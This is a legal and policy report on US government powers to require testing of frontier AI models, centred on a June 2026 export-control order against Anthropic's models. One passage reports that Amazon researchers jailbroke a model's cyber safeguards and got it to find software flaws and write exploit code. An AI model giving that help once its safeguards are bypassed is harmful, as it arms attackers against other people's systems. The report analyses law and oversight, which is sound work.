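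This law gives the government its best existing power to stop a release. BIS can also act very quickly. Congress exempted most export-control work from notice and comment, and BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a given item or transaction. BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia on 26 August 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia, and the requirement took effect immediately. In June 2026 BIS used its export-control powers on AI models for the first time, telling Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

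The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require testing only indirectly, through the conditions it attaches to export licences. It could license a developer to serve foreign customers once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the model. A developer willing to serve only Americans could decline, but few large companies would want to give up their foreign customers or their own foreign engineers.

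Controls can fall behind the technology even when an agency can issue orders quickly. After BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered its chips to fall just inside the limits and began selling the new versions there. BIS announced a rule covering the altered chips in October 2023, a year after the first restrictions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned that if companies redesigned chips in this way, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

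The gap is bigger for open models, because the regulations generally do not cover software published for anyone to use. A developer that posts its weights online may therefore escape them entirely. BIS could try to control the weights before publication, but it would face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also argue that restricting open release or online access would still be a prior restraint, an advance ban on speech of the kind courts are least willing to allow. LawAI is more hopeful about controlling weights, since they determine what a computer does and nobody can read them as a message.

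### Emergency economic powers and the technology supply chain

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. LawAI suggests that the government could use the Act to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in early 2026 when it struck down most of the president's emergency tariffs.

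President Biden's 2023 order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as well as the Defense Production Act (DPA). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. This drew less controversy than the DPA reporting duty, probably because it concerned foreigners.

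Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, with its regulations, also lets Commerce examine a transaction involving information and communications technology from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. Commerce can demand documents, then prohibit the transaction or allow it subject to safeguards. In June 2024 it banned sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software to Americans, the first ban on a particular company's products under these rules.

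Commerce could therefore bar an American business from offering a Chinese model until CAISI has tested it. Of the laws in this section, this one comes closest to an existing power to require testing, but it does not cover the American companies whose models caused the incidents of mid-2026. It would also be hard to enforce for an open Chinese model, because any American can download the weights and run them privately.

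### Shutting down computers in an emergency

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain radio stations and electronic devices during a war or national emergency. Congress was concerned about radio signals that could help enemy ships and aircraft navigate, but the Act defines "device" so broadly that the term could arguably include the computers in a data centre. According to LawAI, no president has used this section, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to AI. At best it would let the government switch off the computers, a power unsuited to examining a model.

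### Government purchasing

Under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, the president can set federal purchasing policy, and courts have usually upheld conditions on contractors that have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency in procurement. A standard contract clause could require AI suppliers to give CAISI their models before release, and even forbid them to release a model that had not passed testing. LawAI thinks the government could extend the clause to bar contractors from dealing with companies that refuse, and that courts would likely uphold this.

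The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a chapter of its longer AI report with the group Governing for Impact, favours wide use of the government's purchasing powers but records that challengers won injunctions against two of President Biden's contractor rules, on Covid-19 vaccination and the minimum wage. A testing clause for AI products would be more closely linked to what the government buys than either of those rules, though the link would be weaker if the clause covered models that the government never intends to buy.

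A company can give up federal business, and a different administration can use the same contracting power for the opposite purpose. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, Pentagon AI contracts include terms permitting "any lawful use", which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 6(b) lets it demand information to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

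Requiring new tests would take longer. The FTC would have to argue that releasing a model without reasonable testing was unfair to consumers because it was likely to cause substantial injury that they could not avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. It has made a similar argument about data security. Most of those cases ended in settlements in which companies agreed to better practices and outside audits. In several, the FTC made companies delete models built from improperly collected data. LawAI thought such settlements could be a stopgap for AI.

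The FTC may find it easier to prosecute a company for a broken promise than for an unsafe practice. A company that tells its customers an independent auditor has checked its controls, when no auditor has, is arguably deceiving them. The FTC could therefore give the Joint Commitment some legal force, even though the text is not binding. However, the FTC works one company at a time, generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under section 5, and has little experience with weapons or national security.

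### What NIST and CAISI can do

Neither NIST nor CAISI has a general power to compel developers to act. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to the law firm Haug Partners, a pending bill known as the GAAIA would give CAISI authority to make rules and would subject developers to audits that CAISI oversees. Congress would not need to grant these powers if CAISI already had them.

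Since CAISI could run tests that another agency had ordered, the table rates the laws rather than the agencies.

| Law | Demand information | Require a test | Delay or stop a release | Punish refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Through Title VII | Arguable, as a compelled contract | Doubtful, by allocating chips | Yes, with small fines or prison |
| DPA Title III | From companies that take the money | As a funding condition | As a funding condition | Loss of the money |
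| DPA Title VII | Yes | Doubtful, as an "inspection" | No | Yes, with small fines or prison |
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, about exports | As a licence condition | Yes, if foreigners would get access, but generally not for published weights | Yes, with heavy fines or prison |
| IEEPA | Yes, about foreign transactions | Arguable, for foreign sales | Arguable, for foreign sales | Yes, with heavy fines or prison |
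| Technology supply-chain rules | Yes, about foreign adversaries' products | As a condition of allowing those products | Yes, for those products | Yes, with heavy fines or prison |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | No | No | Untested power to shut down devices | In theory |
| Federal procurement | From contractors | From contractors | As a contract term | Loss of contracts |
| FTC Act | Yes | By settlement or order, case by case | By settlement or order, case by case | For ignoring a demand or breaking an order |
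| NIST and CAISI's own powers | No | No | No | No |

### How far lawyers think the existing laws stretch

LawAI's short answer was that existing laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. But it judged the DPA, export controls, IEEPA, funding conditions and the FTC's powers promising for parts of such a system, and it expected new uses of export controls in the near future. The order against Anthropic two years later confirmed that expectation.

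In May 2026, when the White House was considering a system of government review before release, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president had no authority to mandate such vetting. They briefly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act, as requiring readings that courts would probably reject, and spent more time on the DPA. They described the DPA's Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. In their view, its information power exists to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war, and handing a model to the government does not fit that purpose.

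Ball and Frazier disagree with LawAI largely over one phrase in Section 705, which covers information that the president considers necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration of" the DPA. If the phrase means that every demand must support the Act's other work of keeping industry supplied, Ball and Frazier are right, and even the Biden reporting duty was legally doubtful. If the president has broad discretion over what is appropriate, a demand for test results is probably lawful. Under neither reading is it clear that officials could demand the model itself.

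Ball and Frazier left export controls out of their list. Less than six weeks after they published, Commerce used those controls to restrict two models. The omission is serious in an argument about what the president can force developers to do. Commerce's order does not refute their main claim, however, because it restricted access and did not set up a vetting process. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also understated executive power by reporting that any regulations would have to come from Congress.

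As an alternative, Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened important computer systems, it would alert CISA. CISA's director could then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently and, if so, draw on a federal response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others strengthen their defences. The proposal uses existing law sensibly, since compulsion is unnecessary if every developer cooperates, but it includes no way to compel a developer that refuses.

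Other writers want the government to use its existing powers more boldly. The Center for American Progress chapter argued that agencies "cannot and should not wait" for new legislation, although its detailed contracting proposals mostly concerned AI tools for managing workers. In a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, treats the DPA as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. He would reserve the allocation power for emergencies, such as a war or a rival's sudden breakthrough. But he doubts that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, because Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. Compulsory testing would depend most on the power to force such contracts.

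Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June 2026 order cites no statutory basis, and predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had none. Still, the administration seems able to get some of what it wants by asking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

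### The powers that are missing

No existing law clearly lets the government require an American developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing when the company has no federal contract, needs no export licence and has broken no earlier order. Such a requirement is most of what people mean by mandatory testing. The classified benchmark under the June order could supply the test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it scaffolding for a mandatory regime, but the benchmark does not oblige anyone to use it.

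The government also lacks a general power to block a domestic release. Export controls can make a release commercially unattractive by cutting off foreign users, and an FTC settlement could bind one company at a time. An American developer that does no business with the government could put an open model online now, and officials who tried to stop it would have to defend against a free-speech claim.

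Nobody has a clear duty to report AI incidents to a federal agency. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act might support one, as it did the reports required by the Biden administration, but only while Congress keeps the section in force. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Internal use is the hardest of these to cover under current law, because a company that runs a model only on its own computers, with American staff, does not export or sell anything.

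The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

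## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest AI models, and the company shut both models down for everyone that evening. Commerce used an is-informed letter, so it needed no new law or regulation. It lifted the controls 18 days later. The letter did not order a test, but by then CAISI had tested a new safeguard and Anthropic had made commitments about its future models.

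### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

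Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks probably existed.

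Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take its report seriously.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed minor flaws that were already known.

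Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to law firm HSF Kramer's article *License to model* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. The restriction applied to foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff.

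Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Commerce therefore caused a domestic shutdown that no existing law clearly lets it order. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify its American users next time, it could obey a similar order and keep serving them, so Commerce might not get the same result.

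The order came much faster than government action in the other cases. The binding text came three days after the launch, and compliance followed within hours. TSA, which also had an emergency power, took nearly three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack to issue its first directive.

### How strong the evidence was

Anthropic later ran its own comparison and reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing beyond what other models already offered, and the order singled out one product for an ability that many models share.

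Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its claims are specific enough for others to check, and Commerce published no evaluation to compare them with. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but Congress and the public have no way of knowing what CAISI told Lutnick before he signed.

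A regulator might also have good reason to act before the evidence is complete. A publicly released model can do harm while officials check a report about it, and they can restore access later. This argument supports a short suspension better than an open-ended one.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained subject to the controls, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first, though only for users the government had vetted.

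On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and passes them to an older model.

Anthropic also accepted conditions about its conduct. It agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, as the law firm newsletter Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* summarises them. In its own announcement it went further and promised four things:

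- early access for government evaluators to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models;
- quick reports to officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research with the government;
- work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry.

The first promise covers some parts of a testing duty. It roughly identifies the models to be tested and puts the test before broad release, but it sets no pass mark and does not settle what officials may do after a bad result.

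Lutnick reserved the right in the withdrawal letter to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter. Anthropic's earlier agreement with CAISI included no such threat. The company's promises are still voluntary in form, but it could lose access to every foreign customer if it breaks them. That makes them harder to break than the Joint Commitment it signed with five other companies in September.

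### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first legal ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the provision, telling a person that a licence is required is one kind of interim control, so Commerce had good authority for using a letter.

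Commerce had weaker authority for skipping the steps that come before its letter. The same section of the Act sets up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, with public comment. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a 12-question letter asking whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce could not have held a comment period on Fable 5 in the three days after its launch. It would have to argue either that an earlier, broader finding covered the model or that interim controls can come before the process.

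The second ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Freifeld reported that Lutnick warned of this risk in his letter. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the concern has a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities.

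But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national, so a Canadian accountant in Toronto needed a licence as much as a Russian intelligence officer did. The government could fairly argue that anonymous subscribers would easily evade a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users, because spies lie about where they live. That does not explain why Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew, had to stop work on the models for two weeks. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June suggests that he came to recognise this.

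According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce fairly regularly uses is-informed letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but the article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

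The main objection to the order applies to both grounds. Commerce can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer, and it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

The relevant export law covers sending a controlled item out of the country. It also covers the "deemed export", in which a company in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person and the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of the model fits badly with either, because the user never receives its weights, design or source code. The model stays on the company's servers, and the user receives only its answers.

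BIS's past statements support this argument. In a 2016 rule, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, since the user has not learned the technology from it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown points out that the opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have widely relied on them.

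In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Opponents of the order argue that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

The government's likely reply has two parts, copying and misuse.

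The argument about copying concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what Fable 5 can do, Commerce could argue that providing access gradually transfers the technology itself.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is nearly unreadable. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release, it is difficult to see why the possibility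 of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

That comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because the object-code exclusion is part of the deemed-export rule. Sending object code abroad can still be an export. For a user in Paris, the government instead has to show that Anthropic sent the model, or some controlled part of it, out of the country.

The argument about misuse avoids this difficulty by treating the models' answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as technology. Anthropic plainly sends answers to users abroad, so on this theory Commerce could require a licence for certain kinds of output.

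A ban on the whole model would be harder to justify, since nearly all of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. That would turn the case into a factual dispute about how well the safeguards worked. Lutnick did not lay the basis for this argument in his letter, which named the two models rather than any category of answer and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

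Anthropic could also have invoked the exception for published software and information. This would have helped the company most if it lost the argument about access. If answering a user's question counts as transferring the technology, then Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to anyone in the world who wanted a subscription, which closely resembles publication.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" facially plausible, whereas the *Harvard Law Review* essay found the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. They relied on different evidence, because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Commerce was using. Judging by the published text, the objection seems stronger than the government's case for ordinary use of the models. The government's case is stronger for dangerous outputs and strongest for the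 weights. But a control on the weights alone would have applied only to the foreign employees who handle them, and Fable 5 would have stayed online.

Commerce had a more orderly option than sending a letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer could then see whether its model was close to being controlled. This would take longer, and officials would first have to decide what to measure.

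### Review inside the government and in Congress

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not undergone interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. A single department can therefore impose a licence requirement more easily than it can grant a licence.

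TSA's emergency pipeline directives, by contrast, lapse after 90 days unless the oversight board ratifies them. A similar check on the Anthropic order would not have changed anything in June, because Commerce lifted the controls well within 90 days. It might have mattered if the negotiations had failed.

The four House members asked Lutnick much the same questions a court would. They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and whether they had given the company a chance to fix it. They also asked what criteria would determine when access would be restored. Lutnick had until 26 June to reply, and he issued the partial exemption that day.

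At the July hearing, members of both parties criticised how BIS was working. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the agency was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected further rules on the release of frontier models.

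In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the June order had none of these qualities.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic chose to negotiate, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, DC (case 1:26-cv-02225). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

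Legion says it had a contractual right to use the model and argues that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which are exempt from controls under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. The IEEPA argument may not help Legion much, because Lutnick relied on export law, a separate statute. The argument that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act is more promising, and Legion needs it most, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond their statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they explained their decision badly.

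Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. No ruling on the order's legality had been reported by early December 2026, and there may never be one, because courts do not normally decide disputes that have ended and Legion's Canadian staff can use Fable 5 again. Legion could argue that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and that the government should not be able to escape judgment by withdrawing an order it might repeat. The government could reply that a new order would depend on new facts.

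The legal question is still open because the settlement came quickly. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get companies a faster and better result than litigation. This is probably right for a single company, since Anthropic had its models back in less time than many courts take to hold a first hearing. The government also benefits because it keeps a power that no judge has examined.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

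OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners rather than to the public. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

According to Steptoe, about 20 organisations received access with White House approval. The list was not public, and other companies had no way to apply. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

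The delay lasted 12 days, compared with 18 for Fable 5. Commerce does not appear to have sent OpenAI a letter, since a request was enough. From the government's point of view, the request also worked better than the order, because nobody lost a product they were already using and no customer had an order to challenge in court.

### The argument over de facto licensing

The administration says developers take part in testing voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 supports this, at least on paper, because its framework does not require a company to submit a model or wait for an answer.

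Critics say the order against Anthropic changed what "voluntary" means. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. His best evidence is the clearance of GPT-5.6, which fits the ordinary definition of de facto licensing because a company waited for approval that no law required.

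Fable 5 is a slightly different case because Anthropic was under an actual licence requirement for its foreign users from 12 to 30 June, whether or not Commerce had the power to impose one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying, when he lifted the requirement, that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Still, his use of "approve" suggests that the scheme required approval.

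Kessler was more frank at the July hearing, when Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward if the scheme was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignored the June order's process, and that companies now knew this.

There are reasons to be cautious about calling this a system. The evidence is one order and one delayed launch, both in the same fortnight, while the agencies were still writing their framework. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This makes the order look less like a general licensing policy but also more arbitrary, particularly as the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The framework the agencies finished in August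 may have replaced ad hoc requests with fixed steps, but outsiders could not tell, because the administration had still not published it when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October.

Formal licensing would in some ways be better for companies. A licence applicant normally knows the criteria, has an application form and can appeal. OpenAI had none of these in June. The lack of criteria also matters to the public, because nobody can say what standard GPT-5.6 met on 8 July that it had not met on 26 June. Conner worries that a president could use the same discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. He presents this danger as hypothetical and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

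Others accept the pressure but want better tools for applying it. An article from CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, grants that voluntary frameworks may in practice need "tools with real coercive weight", but criticises the use of a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a model that officials had reviewed before launch. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate security problems and proportionate remedies for them. For example, an order to fix a particular classifier within a week would have dealt with Amazon's report without taking anything offline, but no statute clearly provides for such an order.

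Government requests have extended beyond model releases to research. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is accurate, laboratories do not always do what officials ask.

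### Why companies comply before a rule exists

Economists have studied this kind of compliance in environmental regulation. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a polluting firm that negotiates with a regulator under the threat of legislation. The firm may agree to cut pollution before any law requires it, because it expects to do worse if the talks fail.

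A simplified version needs three quantities. Let V be what the voluntary measure would cost the firm, M what a mandatory one would cost, and p the probability that the government imposes the mandate if the firm refuses. A firm that refuses will pay M with probability p and nothing otherwise, so refusing costs it p × M on average. A firm that accepts pays V for certain. It should therefore accept whenever

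V ≤ p × M.

Suppose a mandate would cost a developer 100 units. If the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of a mandate, it will accept voluntary measures costing up to 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the chance rises to 80 per cent, it will accept measures costing up to 80. It would therefore reject a 30-day government review that cost it 50 in lost sales when the chance was 30 per cent, but accept the same review when the chance was 80 per cent.

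The order against Anthropic plausibly raised p for every other developer. Before 12 June, a company could reasonably think that Commerce would never use export controls to take a chatbot away from its users. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a delay it openly disliked. The order may also have raised M by showing that a control aimed at foreigners could shut a product down worldwide. According to Thomas and colleagues, both companies had confidentially filed to go public, so it was a bad time to lose a flagship product.

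The simple model assumes that accepting the voluntary measure removes the threat. Anthropic's experience contradicts this. It gave the government access to Fable 5 before launch and received the order anyway. If a cooperative firm still faces a probability q of a mandate, accepting costs V + q × M on average, and the firm should accept only if

V ≤ (p − q) × M.

With M at 100 and q at 0.2, the limits fall considerably:

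| Chance of a mandate after refusal | Highest acceptable cost if cooperation removes the threat | Highest acceptable cost if a 20% chance remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 |

A government weakens its own threat when it punishes companies that cooperate. It gets more from developers if they believe that those who submit their models will be left alone, so even an official who wants as much leverage as possible has a reason to favor published criteria.

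Another limit of the model is that nobody can observe p or M, so one can explain any decision afterwards by choosing suitable values. The inequality also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, but a company about to sell its shares might pay well over p × M to avoid a sudden shutdown. The legal doubts about the June order should lower p, but not by much if the order does its damage within days and a court would need months to annul it.

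Acceptance also doesn't show that the voluntary measure is good. In Segerson and Miceli's full model, the result depends partly on which side has more bargaining power, and a firm with more power can end up doing less than a law would have required. A developer might accept a weak review because it expects Congress to impose a tougher one.

Finally, the simple version has only one firm, but AI developers watch each other closely. Waiting 12 days hurts OpenAI more if its rivals can launch in the meantime, so V depends on whether officials ask everyone to wait. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage. M could then be smaller than V for a company that already tests its models carefully, and that company might prefer the mandate to the voluntary scheme.

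## Whether testing bodies could run a compulsory system

A law requiring developers to submit their models would achieve little if nobody was ready to test them. CAISI and AISI have some of what a compulsory system would need on its first day.

| Needed on the first day | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can attack a model and interpret the results | Headcount unpublished, budget around $15 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
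| Secure access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, and interrupted in September 2026 |
| Computing power | No published figure | Priority use of public supercomputers |
| Written test procedures | Guidance, some of it still in draft | Its own test networks and published methods |
| A register of covered developers, to show who is late | None | None |
| Protection of trade secrets | Terms in each agreement | Terms agreed with each developer |
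| An official who can delay a release, and another who hears appeals | None | None |

A legislature could create the register and appoint the officials fairly cheaply. Staff and written procedures would take longer.

### Money, staff and procedures

NIST's web page for CAISI under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out the centre's duties but gives no headcount or budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for its existing work. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP's figure is probably the better guide, because Almeida treats CAISI and the AI Safety Institute as separate bodies, even though the Commerce Department had turned the institute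 into CAISI in June 2025.

If a tester costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a January 2026 hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

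In 2025, AISI reported funding of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. In the roughly two years to December 2025, it tested more than 30 advanced models.

CAISI's 40-odd evaluations average about 23 a year, if it did them all between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026. The total includes evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download, which CAISI can test without the developer's cooperation. Both bodies also chose what to test and when to stop, whereas a compulsory system would require them to test every model submitted, by a deadline.

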